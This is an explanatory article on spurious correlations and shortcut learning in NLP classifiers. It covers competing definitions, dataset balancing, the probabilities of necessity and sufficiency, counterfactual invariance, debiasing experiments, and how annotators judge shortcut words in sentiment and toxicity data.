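Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of the word. Schwartz and Stanovsky find three in research on language processing. The table shows how each applies to the two running examples.

| Definition | A correlation is spurious if ... | "Spielberg" and a positive label | "Amazing" and a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenuine | there is no real reason for it | Spurious | Not spurious |
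| Ungeneralizable | it doesn't hold in new contexts | Spurious | Depends on the contexts |
| Every-word | it links any single word to a label | Spurious | Spurious |

Schwartz and Stanovsky place Wang and Culotta's work under the first definition. They like its aim, that models should learn about the world rather than the quirks of a dataset, but consider the definition somewhat subjective. For example, people can disagree about whether "not" is a genuine sign of contradiction. A genuine word can also mislead a model in a sarcastic sentence, so some researchers might count it as spurious.

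The second definition requires a decision about which new contexts matter, even though it looks more objective. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) note that researchers rarely specify these contexts. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so requiring correlations to generalise without limit would make all of them spurious. For example, "amazing" remains a reliable sign of praise in next year's film reviews but would be an unreliable one in a collection of sarcastic posts.

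The main attraction of the every-word definition is that it requires no such judgement. A researcher can apply the z-test to a dataset without deciding what any word means. The drawback is that the test flags both "amazing" and "Spielberg" without distinguishing between them.

### Can anyone balance the words away?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing a dataset fails in two opposite ways. Balancing means adding, removing or reweighting examples until no word correlates with a label, and it is the obvious remedy if every single-word correlation is spurious.

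Balancing single words is not enough. In their four-text dataset, a model can get every training example right by memorising pairs of words, such as "very good" for positive. It then labels "not very good" positive because the text contains "very good", and it has to guess the label of "good" alone, which contains no pair. If a correlation with one word is spurious because context can overturn it, so is a correlation with two words.

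Serrano and colleagues found something similar in real data. They studied only natural language inference and duplicate-question detection, because they consider the every-word assumption relatively uncontroversial for those tasks. They reweighted the training examples to bring the labels closer to balanced for thousands of words at once. The average deviation from an even split fell from 0.057 to 0.040 across 3,866 words in SNLI, and from 0.154 to 0.047 in a collection of question pairs from Quora.

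Models trained on the reweighted data were still more accurate on test examples where a word appeared with its usual label than on those where it appeared with an unusual one. In both collections, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 80,000 tries. Two-word sequences had become less balanced after reweighting. For 200 chosen at random, the average deviation rose from 0.059 to 0.122 in SNLI and from 0.215 to 0.224 in the Quora pairs. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the models relearned the single-word associations through these longer sequences. They also mention the possibility that extra weight on a few unusual examples can't replace a variety of them. In a third collection, QNLI, word correlations were weaker from the start, and the evidence of bias in pretrained models largely disappeared after reweighting.

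Balancing pairs of words as well, then triples, and so on, eventually leaves a model nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this with XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. As in the four-text dataset, neither input predicts the output alone, but the two together determine it. If the pairs are balanced too, each pair occurs equally often with each output, so the inputs no longer predict the output at all. The same happens with language once the balanced combinations are as long as the longest text. A whole review is itself a combination of words, so it would have to appear equally often as positive and as negative.

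Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing would remove the spurious correlations and keep the useful signal. They doubt researchers should look for it, because readers constantly depend on default meanings. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader assumes so unless the text suggests otherwise. A model trained on data in which gifts please and displease people equally often would lack that default. By the same reasoning, "positive" is a sensible guess from the word "amazing" alone.

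A default can still be wrong. Schwartz and Stanovsky give the example "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film. A RoBERTa model trained on SST-2 labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods of measuring importance each placed "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. One sentence can't show how common such errors are, but Schwartz and Stanovsky use it to argue that a model should be able to abstain when the context is insufficient. Their defence of defaults also excludes social stereotypes, such as links between professions and gender, which they think developers have good reason to keep out of models.

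### Purpose and causation

Much of the dispute is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues want to test understanding, and the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews makes the test too easy. Someone who runs a review site wants correct labels, and the same correlation helps a classifier produce them. They can disagree about whether to keep the correlation even if they agree on every fact about "amazing".

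Research practice also suggests that purpose matters more than any formal definition. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts in machine learning and recorded why each considered them a problem. The reasons were failure to generalise (44% of papers), irrelevance to the task (36%), social or ethical harm (28%), and a difference from how humans do the task (18%), with some papers giving more than one. Only 12 papers, or 4%, used a causal definition. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness depends more on what a developer or user expects of a model than on the data. The 4% probably understates how often researchers think causally, because a researcher who calls a director's name irrelevant to sentiment likely means that changing the name would not change the sentiment.

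Ravuru and Srivastava's work combines the two approaches. Their formal definition is purely statistical and close to the every-word one. It counts a pattern as spuriously correlated with a label if the pattern's presence changes the label's probability. Taken literally, this would include "terrific". But their method begins by asking a language model for patterns that are not logically necessary for the task, and it later removes each pattern from texts while preserving the meaning. On sentiment data, it found no pattern that the classifiers exploited, probably because the opening request excluded words like "terrific", which the classifiers can hardly have ignored. If so, a judgement about the task settled the status of these words before any statistics were computed.

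Purpose alone can't separate "amazing" from "Spielberg", however. The table compares them under three aims.

| Aim | Correlation with "amazing" | Correlation with "Spielberg" |
|---|---|---|
| Label more reviews from the same source | Useful | Useful |
| Test whether a model understands sentences | Should be balanced | Should be balanced |
| Label reviews from a different source or period | Usually still useful | Unreliable |

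Under each of the first two aims, "amazing" and the director's name are judged the same way. They are judged differently only under the third, because the sentiment of a review depends causally on the meaning of "amazing", which will be much the same next year, but not on the director's name. Developers who check the importance list of a sentiment classifier usually have the third aim, since they will run it on reviews that nobody has written yet. For them "amazing" is not a shortcut, although a model can still give it too much weight.

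## Can a model rely too much on a genuine word?

A sentiment classifier gives "amazing" too much weight if it labels "hardly amazing" positive. "Amazing" is legitimate evidence, but "hardly" reverses its meaning here. Wang and Culotta's annotators use a yes-or-no test to sort words into genuine and spurious. The test can't capture this error because it doesn't specify how much weight a genuine word should have or in which sentences.

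Joshi and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with two probabilities from the literature on causation. Both concern the correct label, not the model's output.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a text's correct label would change if another word replaced the one in question. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that putting the word into a text with a different label would produce the label in question. In symbols:

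PN = p( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y )

PS = p( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y )

Here xᵢ is the word, x₋ᵢ is the rest of the text and y is the label. Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) is the label the text would have with the word in place, and Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) is the label it would have if a random word that fits the context replaced it. The conditions after the bar describe the starting text, which has both the word and the label for PN and neither for PS.

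For example, "The film is not good" is negative. Suppose four replacements for "not" are equally likely: "very", "really", "quite" and "hardly". The first three make the sentence positive and "hardly" leaves it negative, so the PN of "not" is 0.75 in this context. To find its PS, we start from positive sentences without "not" and swap it in for one word. "The film is very good" becomes "The film is not good", which is negative, so the PS is 1 in that context. "The film is never dull" becomes "The film is not dull", which is still positive, so the PS is 0. If these two contexts were the only ones and equally common, the average PS would be 0.5.

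The table places three words on the two scales.

| Word and label | Probability of necessity | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg", positive | Near 0, because another name leaves the verdict as it was | Near 0, because the name doesn't turn a complaint into praise |
| "terrific", positive | High if it is the only praise in the text, lower otherwise | High, because "The film is dull" becomes "The film is terrific" |
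| "not", negative | High, because removing it often reverses the verdict | Limited, because the result depends on the word it negates |

The placement of "terrific" is an inference, but Joshi and colleagues give a similar phrase, "the movie is brilliant", as an example of a sufficient feature. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, so they call both "Spielberg" and "not" spurious. They separate irrelevant features like "Spielberg", which have a low PN, from necessary ones like "not". By Wang and Culotta's test, "not" would usually be genuine.

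Joshi and colleagues estimated PN by having a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen natural language inference examples, then labelling the results themselves. The estimate was 0.8 for negation and 0 for a punctuation mark they had inserted. Twenty examples are enough to show a difference this large, but too few to estimate the value for negation precisely. Joshi and colleagues give no such estimates for PS, so their claim that "not" has a low PS is a judgement about language.

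Both probabilities also vary from text to text. Film titles are usually irrelevant to sentiment, but in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", the title conveys the sentiment. Conversely, "The woman was happy" contradicts "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" because of "angrily", and the two sentences would still contradict each other without "not".

A model can therefore misuse "not" by ignoring it, in which case it will label "not good" positive, or by treating it as proof that the text is negative, in which case it will label "not bad" negative. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the second error may occur because "not" appeared mostly in negative training examples, or because the model never learned how negation combines with other words.

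### When praise is redundant

A sentiment word can be sufficient for a positive label without being necessary. "This movie is excellent and marvelous" stays positive if "excellent" is replaced with a neutral word. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*, measured how a word's effect depends on the rest of the sentence in Amazon reviews of Kindle books. A positive word raised the estimated probability of a positive label by 0.547 on average when the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of positive and negative words, but by only 0.239 when the rest had three more positive words than negative ones.

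They also show how to estimate PN and PS from data if a word never pushes the label in the opposite direction. For a positive word, let p₁ be the probability of a positive label with the word present, and p₀ the probability in the same context without it. Under this condition, their formulas simplify to PN = 1 − p₀/p₁ and PS = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀). The numbers below are made up.

| Rest of the sentence | p₀ | p₁ | Effect (p₁ − p₀) | PN | PS |
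|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other praise | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Other praise | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

In this example, other praise halves the word's effect and its necessity but leaves its sufficiency unchanged. A small average effect is therefore poor evidence that a word is a shortcut. If removing "excellent" barely changes a model's prediction, the model may still be using the word correctly.

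Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail in sentences with "not", "never" or "hardly". It clearly fails for "not" itself, which makes "good" negative and "bad" positive. Their formulas therefore can't settle the status of "not", the word for which they are most needed.

### Should predictions ignore the feature?

For a feature like a director's name, the ideal is easy to state: changing it should never change the prediction. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this property counterfactual invariance. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to a piece of information Z if

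f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. If Z is the type of cuisine, "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" should get the same output.

Invariance to Z is a good aim when the association is purely spurious, meaning that Z has no bearing on the label beyond a correlation in the data. Veitch and colleagues prove that in this case, under some further conditions, the best invariant classifier also has the best worst-case performance when that correlation changes. In other cases, invariance can discard information that would be useful everywhere. Suppose a classifier predicts whether shoppers will find a review helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful as a result. A classifier invariant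 to sentiment has to ignore the extra detail, because a less enthusiastic version of the review would have lacked it.

Joshi and colleagues object to invariance for necessary features because the correct label often depends on a word like "not". They object to competency problems for the same reason. They consider necessary features more common in language tasks than irrelevant ones.

One of Veitch and colleagues' own experiments seems to contradict this. In MNLI, another large inference dataset, negation words are associated with the contradiction label, as "nobody" is in SNLI. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty meant to reduce its dependence on negation, then grouped the pairs by label and by whether they contained negation. The penalty substantially raised accuracy in the worst group and only slightly lowered overall accuracy. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave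 every pair the same label, and accuracy in the worst group fell to zero.

The penalty, however, requires less than invariance. Among pairs with the same correct label, it pushes the model to produce the same distribution of outputs for those with negation as for those without. A perfect classifier would meet this condition because its output would always equal the correct label, yet its prediction would still change whenever removing "not" changed that label. Veitch and colleagues say that the condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. Their result supports reducing a model's excess reliance on negation, which Joshi and colleagues also want, rather than making the model ignore the word.

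### What debiasing does to each kind of feature

Joshi and colleagues compared irrelevant and necessary features on MNLI with RoBERTa-large. For the irrelevant feature, they edited the data so that 25% of the pairs ended in "!!", and 90% of those pairs were labeled "neutral", meaning neither entailment nor contradiction. Their main necessary feature was word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence breaks the entailment. They estimated the PN of overlap at 0.7.

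In one experiment, they balanced the labels so that the feature no longer predicted them, then trained a model on one group of pairs and tested it on another. Accuracy was similar for pairs with and without "!!". But models trained on pairs with more than 80% overlap did poorly on pairs with less than 20%, especially on entailments. These models weren't necessarily still using overlap as a shortcut. A high-overlap entailment may only require knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", while a low-overlap one may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

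They also tried to erase each feature from the vectors inside the model. The method trains a simple classifier to detect the feature in the vectors, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. By about 300 rounds, the method had largely removed overlap, and accuracy had dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs without entailment. Removing "!!" had little effect on accuracy. When they removed negation, accuracy stayed much higher than it had with overlap, but it eventually dropped suddenly too.

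Finally, they applied four debiasing methods during training and measured how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature from the model's vectors. Higher numbers in the table mean easier recovery.

| Training method | Word overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling (drop examples until feature and label are independent) | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
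| Product of experts (train alongside a model that absorbs the bias) | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss (give less weight to examples a biased model gets right) | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO (concentrate on the worst group) | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

No method made overlap or negation harder to recover from the vectors. Joshi and colleagues explain that a model has to represent "not" to represent "not good". Two methods made "!!" much harder to recover and a third made it slightly harder, but debiased focal loss made it slightly easier. Even after subsampling, the simple classifier detected "!!" with 97.7% accuracy. Recovering a feature doesn't prove that the predictions depend on it.

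"!!" is an artificial mark and overlap is a natural property of sentences, so they differ in more than necessity. Joshi and colleagues avoid this problem in a further test with small networks and sequences of ten whole numbers. In one task, the label was 1 if the first two numbers matched, so the presence of a 2 was irrelevant. In the other, the label was 1 if either the first two numbers matched or a 2 was present, but not both. As the correlation between the 2 and the label weakened, the 2 became harder to recover in the first task but remained easy to recover in the second, even with no correlation.

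### A rating written into the review

Some reviewers on IMDB, a film website, end their reviews with a score such as "3 out of 10". The score is relevant evidence, unlike a director's name, because it states the reviewer's verdict.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) showed how strongly a model can depend on a genuine word in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*. They built a program that finds small edits that change a classifier's prediction, and applied it to a RoBERTa-large model trained on IMDB reviews. One review praised a film's characters, acting and comic moments and ended with "7/10". Changing only the score to "4/10" made the prediction negative. They then examined 902 reviews in which the program had changed at most 5% of the text. The program tended to replace high ratings with low ones to get a negative prediction, and low ratings with high ones to get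 a positive prediction.

Ross and colleagues conclude that the model "may ignore" a review's content when it includes a score. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites this work as partial evidence for a stronger claim, that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB learn to largely ignore the text of such reviews. The 902 reviews can't show how often this happens, because Ross and colleagues selected them for their small edits.

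In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and edited the ratings in 100 others.

| Edit to the rating | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove it | 9% |
| Replace it with 10 minus the rating | 34% |
| Replace it with 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

In this model, 62% of predictions stayed the same even when an extreme rating contradicted the review, so "largely ignore" is too strong. The model could usually reach the same prediction without the rating, but a contradictory rating overrode the text in more than a third of cases. Ross and colleagues used a larger model, which may have relied on ratings more.

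A changed prediction isn't always a mistake. IMDB labels come from the reviewers' star ratings, so a glowing text that ends with "4/10" would probably have a negative label. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the rating an artifact only because they assume the task is to infer sentiment from free text that doesn't already contain the answer. If the task is to recover the reviewer's verdict by any means, the rating may be the best evidence in the review.

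Bastings and colleagues define a shortcut as a learned rule that one would not expect to hold under a slight distribution shift. "3 out of 10" doesn't fit this definition neatly, because it is a bad score on any website, but a model that relies on scores out of ten may still fail on new reviews. If those reviews have no ratings, the model would have little evidence to use, and if they use a five-star scale, it would misinterpret a good score of 4 as a bad one. The cue also consists of several tokens, and Bastings and colleagues point out that "3" alone doesn't indicate a negative review. A developer who finds "3" on a list of important single words therefore can't tell whether the model uses the whole rating or only the digit.

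Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, argue that the right amount of reliance on a rating is usually neither zero nor total. They compare two reviews that contain "8/10". One is negative overall, so the rating can mislead a classifier. The text of the other is ambiguous, and the rating helps. They propose training the model so that a feature's effect on the prediction matches τ, its estimated effect on the correct label. One version of their method adds a penalty for each feature, proportional to

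( f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) − τ )²,

where f(X, 1) is the model's output for a text with the feature, and f(X, 0) is its output without it. If a rating should raise the probability of a positive label by 0.3 but raises the model's output by 0.7, the squared difference is 0.16. Setting τ to zero gives the demand for invariance as a special case.

This lets a developer choose and measure how much the model relies on a word. But τ is an average, and the penalty pushes the rating's effect towards the same value in every review. The two reviews with "8/10" suggest that the effect should be larger when the text is ambiguous.

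### Words that change sides

Other words change status depending on their sense or the kind of text. Wang and Culotta found examples when they tried to identify genuine words with a sentiment lexicon, a ready-made list of positive and negative words. "Joke" is favourable in a sentence about a man who tells funny jokes, but "This movie is a joke" is an insult. The word helps determine the label in both sentences, but in opposite directions. An importance list that gives "joke" one averaged score can hide this difference, and a score near zero might mean that the model handles both senses well or that it ignores the word.

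"Typo" was missing from the lexicon, and it expresses no opinion in most texts. But in a review of a Kindle book, it usually refers to a defect in the product, so Wang and Culotta count it as a genuine negative word there. In a film review, it would more likely refer to the reviewer's own spelling, so a model that treated it as a complaint about the film would be using a shortcut.

Changing the task can have the same effect even when the word's meaning stays the same. "Unhappy" is a negative word, so it is useful evidence for a sentiment classifier. But it isn't toxic, so a classifier would be wrong to flag a comment as abusive because it contains the word.

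### Task, context and degree

In sentiment analysis, a director's name should almost never affect the prediction, so any consistent effect is too much. To judge whether a model relies too much on "not", "joke" or "3 out of 10", one has to specify the task, the texts in which the word or phrase appears, and how far it should move the prediction in them.

A model's reliance on a necessary feature is hard to measure. Changing "not" and watching the prediction isn't enough, because the prediction often should change. A tester has to keep the feature and alter the context instead, which can introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues compared two sets of sentence pairs that have high word overlap but no entailment. BERT classified 82.5% of the pairs from MNLI correctly, but only 12.9% of those from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. RoBERTa-large classified 93.6% and 56.2%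 correctly. The HANS pairs also require an understanding of passive sentences and words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than too much reliance on overlap.

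## How do annotators tell the two apart?

Wang and colleagues relied on human judgments to measure the share of shortcuts among the top words, which ranged from 2% for SST-2 to 78% for kitchen reviews. They had no answer key showing which words were shortcuts, and they acknowledge that the label can be subjective and depend on context. So they hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, and asked them about one word at a time.

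### The crowd workers' task

Three workers judged each word. Each worker saw the word in several sentences and answered yes or no to the question "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence". If the answer varied between sentences, the worker gave the one that held for most of them. The instructions were to choose "yes" if the highlighted word was a determining factor for the sentiment label, and they included a few example sentences with their shortcuts.

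Suppose the word is "Pyrex", and three of the five sentences praise a glass bowl while two complain about a broken lid. Other words express the praise and the complaints, so the worker should answer "no". "Sharp" is harder to judge because it is praise in "a sharp knife", a complaint in "a sharp edge cut my hand", and neither in "I use it for sharp cheddar". If "sharp" determines the sentiment in three of the five sentences, the worker should answer "yes".

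The examples in the instructions probably helped workers who had never heard of shortcuts. They also showed the workers how the researchers see the distinction, so some of the agreement between workers may come from the shared examples. Wang and colleagues don't say whether two "no" votes were enough to label a word a shortcut or whether all three workers had to vote "no".

### Why "no" means "shortcut"

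The workers would also have answered "no" for "the", "Tuesday" and thousands of other words that nobody would call shortcuts. Their answers are only about the task, so a "no" marks a shortcut here only because an earlier ranking had already identified the word as one that strongly affects the model's predictions.

The workers judge only the word's role in the task and never see what the model does with it. This avoids one kind of bias, since workers who knew that the model had classified a review correctly might be more willing to approve of the words it used. But they also can't catch mistakes in the ranking. If "Cuisinart" ranks high only because BERT splits it into fragments, it will still count as a shortcut, and the error won't show up in shortcut precision, which depends only on the workers' answers.

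### How far the workers agreed

Wang and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.72, which they describe as good agreement. This measure compares how much the answers vary between words with how much they vary between workers who judge the same word:

ICC = σ²_words / (σ²_words + σ²_workers)

The result is 1 if workers always agree about each word, and about 0 if their answers are no more alike for the same word than for different words. For yes-or-no answers, a close approximation is

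ICC ≈ 1 − D / (2p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of "no" answers and D is how often two workers disagree about the same word. The denominator is how often they would disagree if each answered "no" at random with probability p.

If half of all answers are "no", random answers would disagree 50% of the time, and an intraclass correlation of 0.72 means that two workers disagree 14% of the time. When three workers split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so a 14% disagreement rate means that about 21% of the words split the workers two to one. These figures are only illustrative, because Wang and colleagues don't publish the split votes.

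They also don't say which version of the measure they used. Some versions give the reliability of the three answers' average, which is higher than that of a single answer. If 0.72 is the reliability of the average, the value for a single worker is about 0.46, and in the same example one worker disagreed with the other two on about 40% of the words.

Researchers disagree about what level of agreement is acceptable. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that simple yes-or-no schemes typically produce higher agreement than complex ones, so 0.72 is less impressive here than it would be for a complex scheme. The paper adds that people aren't expected to agree on purely subjective matters, such as the best flavour of ice cream. The workers agreed far more than people would on such a question, so their answers can't be only a matter of taste.

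Wang and colleagues also checked whether five sample sentences were enough to judge a word. For a batch of 25 words, they compared the answers of workers who saw five sentences with those of workers who read every sentence containing the word. The answers agreed for 21 of the 25 words (84%). With so few words, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 94%.

Five sentences are enough to judge a word like "Pyrex", which almost never determines the sentiment. A sample that small is more likely to mislead when a word has mixed uses. Suppose a word determines the sentiment in 40% of its sentences, so the correct majority answer is "no". In a random sample of five, it will determine the sentiment in three or more about 32% of the time, and the worker should then answer "yes". Some of the four mismatches may be words of this kind, and others may be due to people answering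 inconsistently.

Wang and colleagues also tried an "unsure" option, but most workers didn't choose it. They may have found the question clear, or they may have worried that an employer would reject a vague answer.

### Two annotators and longer lists

Wang and Culotta had two annotators sort words with large coefficients in a logistic regression. They describe agreement as generally high and give 96% as an example. The annotators disagreed mainly because they knew different slang and abbreviations. Two annotators with the same idea of what counts as evidence can still give different answers if only one knows that an abbreviation is an insult. A dictionary of slang would settle many of these cases, but not a dispute about whether "not" determines sentiment.

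| Collection | Spurious words | Genuine words | Share spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (sentiment) | 90 | 174 | 34% |
| Kindle reviews (sentiment) | 119 | 100 | 54% |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | 40 | 73 | 35% |
| Tweets (toxicity) | 72 | 45 | 62% |

The 34% for film reviews is far above the crowd workers' result for SST-2, where only one of the top 50 words was a shortcut. The two results don't conflict, because Wang and Culotta's annotators judged 264 words and so went much further down a different model's ranking. The shares in the table aren't fully comparable with each other either, because the researchers used a lower cut-off for tweets and considered only words associated with the toxic label in the two toxicity collections.

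The 264 film-review words are also only some of the 366 candidates that passed the cut-off. Wang and Culotta don't explain how they chose which words to label. If they left out the doubtful ones, the 96% agreement rate overstates how well two people would agree on the full list.

One can't compare 96% directly with 0.72, because raw agreement includes agreement by chance. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators checked tweets for scams and for adult content. Raw agreement was above 97% for both, but average agreement after correcting for chance was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. Scams were rare, and two people who almost always answer "no" will agree almost all the time, even if they never pick out the same scam. Scams were also harder to label consistently.

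Agreement is usually corrected for chance as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The table shows the corrected values for a raw agreement of 96% on lists with different shares of shortcuts, assuming both annotators find the same share.

| Share of shortcuts on the list | Agreement expected by chance | Corrected value for 96% raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.92 |
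| 34% | 55% | 0.91 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.78 |
| 2% | 96% | About 0 |

If the 96% agreement applies to the film reviews, where 34% of the labelled words were spurious, it is about 0.91 after correcting for chance, well above the crowd workers' 0.72. The two annotators may have understood the project better than anonymous workers could, or they may have had easier words to label.

The last row matters for SST-2 because, on a list with one shortcut in 50, annotators could agree on 96% of the words without showing any ability to identify shortcuts. Wang and colleagues give a single intraclass correlation for all their annotations, so it isn't clear how reliable the answers for that list were.

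### Lists fixed in advance

Before they examine a model, researchers can also decide which words should not count. Danish Pruthi and colleagues did this in 2020 for a classifier that reads a short biography and labels the person as a surgeon or a physician who isn't a surgeon. Most of the surgeons were men. To encourage models to rely on gendered words, the team strengthened this link by cutting the numbers of female surgeons and male physicians by a factor of ten. They then listed the words to which a robust model should give little attention.

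Wang and colleagues tested their procedure against 12 words from that list. Seven were pronouns ("he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "himself" and "herself"), and five were forms of "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms". The procedure ranked six of the 12 in its top ten and nine in its top 50. Thousands of biographies contain a large vocabulary, so chance can't explain this.

The barred words have an advantage over crowd answers as a test, because Pruthi and colleagues chose them before anyone saw the results. Barring them is also easy to defend, since changing "she" to "he" in a biography doesn't turn a physician into a surgeon. But this was a favourable case, because the researchers had arranged the data to make the gendered words useful to a model.

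A fixed list also covers only the shortcuts its makers thought of, so the 60% share of shortcuts in the top ten is best read as a minimum. The other four words were "reviews", "been", "favorite" and "practices". They count as errors because they aren't on the list, but "favorite" has no bearing on whether a person is a surgeon or a physician. If it is a shortcut too, the true share is at least 70%.

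Pezeshkpour and colleagues used a fixed list in the opposite way, to exempt genuine words. They were looking for artifacts in about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. Before examining the most important words, they removed any that appeared in a hate-speech lexicon, reasoning that such words indicate toxicity and so can't be artifacts. For tweets the model had misclassified, the top remaining words and symbols included "white", "trash", "you" and an exclamation mark.

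A list of single words can mislead. Neither "white" nor "trash" has to be abusive on its own, but together they form an insult, so a model that responds to both may be using good evidence. Exempting words in the lexicon could also hide real problems. Pezeshkpour and colleagues wanted to explain why hate-speech detectors tend to give higher toxicity scores to posts in African-American Vernacular English. If its speakers use some of the exempted words without hostility, those words might be part of the explanation, but the researchers had already excluded them.

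Even a correct list may not be detailed enough to repair a model. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, separated several kinds of spurious artifact from authentic ones in hate-speech data from four platforms. They found that different kinds of spurious artifact need different treatment to make a detector both fair and robust.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

High agreement shows that annotators answer a question the same way, but they can share a mistake. In *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers a related task, language experts wrote test sentences with known labels, and three annotators then labelled each sentence as hateful or not. In some cases at least two of the three contradicted the experts, who reviewed the disagreements and attributed the vast majority to annotators not following the explicit guidelines. The difficult cases included sentences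 that negate a hateful statement and replies that quote one to condemn it. A majority vote would have kept these errors.

Annotators may be least reliable about the words that matter most for fairness. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) measured how much annotators disagreed when labelling social media posts for hate speech. The average disagreement score was 0.30 for posts that mentioned a social group and 0.13 for other posts. These annotators judged whole posts, not the role of individual words. But annotators need to know the correct label to decide whether an identity word determines it, so people who disagree about the label may also disagree about the word.

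Several words that the crowd workers confirmed as shortcuts are debatable. The list for film reviews includes "recycled" and "longest", but both can express criticism, as in "a recycled plot" or "the longest ninety minutes of my life". The workers saw the actual sentences, which may have used the words more neutrally. Still, a developer who reads only the final list would conclude that a sentiment classifier should ignore "recycled".

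The Yelp list also includes "cannot", and whether that word determines the sentiment depends on what "determine" means. Replacing it with "can" in "I cannot recommend this place" reverses the sentiment, so the word is necessary there. But it isn't sufficient by itself, since "I cannot recommend this place enough" is high praise. A worker who thinks the word has to decide the sentiment alone will answer "no", while one who considers replacing it may answer "yes". The question therefore mixes sufficiency and necessity, which Joshi and colleagues treat as separate properties.

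Reducing several sentences to one answer also loses information about context. A word that determines the sentiment in three of five sentences gets the same "yes" as one that does so in all five, even though a model may be using it as a shortcut in the other two. For example, "animated" could be genuine evidence in "an animated performance" but spurious in "an animated film", so a single answer would be wrong for one of them.

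### Words that puzzle people

A word can also look spurious because people don't immediately see how reviewers use it. In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained logistic regressions on 200,000 Amazon reviews from each of five product categories. "Problems" counted towards a positive label because satisfied customers write phrases like "without any problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" counted towards a negative label because customers expect a part to fit and tend to mention it only when it doesn't.

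"Minutes" was a positive word for car products and a negative one for pet supplies. Car owners wrote about how quickly they had installed a product, while pet owners wrote about how soon one broke. In both cases the word is part of a phrase that expresses an opinion, but an annotator who saw only "minutes" on a list might easily dismiss it as a shortcut.

Qu and colleagues gave 300 participants four words each, chosen to be puzzling, and asked which sentiment each word predicted and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Participants who saw only the word got the sentiment right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Only 25% of their answers both had the right sentiment and accepted the word as evidence.

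Qu and colleagues counted "yes" as the correct answer for every word, because leaving any of these words out made the classifier significantly worse. "Spielberg" could pass the same test in a film-review classifier, so the 25% doesn't measure how often people misjudge shortcuts. The result does show that intuition about an isolated word is a poor guide to what the word does in real reviews, at least for words selected to be difficult.

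Other participants had help from a pie chart of how many reviews with the word were positive and negative, 25 reviews of each kind, or common phrases such as "5 minutes to install". Two further groups, who saw the chart with either the reviews or the phrases, did best overall. The chart alone made people more likely to give the right sentiment and to accept the word as evidence, but no better at describing valid situations in which reviewers would use it. Qu and colleagues warn that statistics alone may lead people to accept a model's behaviour without understanding it.

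This warning applies to annotating shortcuts. A chart showing that 90% of reviews with "Spielberg" are positive would encourage annotators to accept the name as legitimate evidence, although they are supposed to question that correlation. Wang and colleagues were right to show sentences instead. But participants in the other study who saw only reviews didn't judge the sentiment significantly better than those who saw only the word, so sentences alone don't solve the problem of puzzling words.

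### The case for asking people

The best defence of these methods is that people decide what a task means. A sentiment label records whether a person liked something, and readers judge what counts as expressing that. If competent readers agree that "Pyrex" doesn't make a kitchen review favourable, no measurement of the model could prove them wrong.

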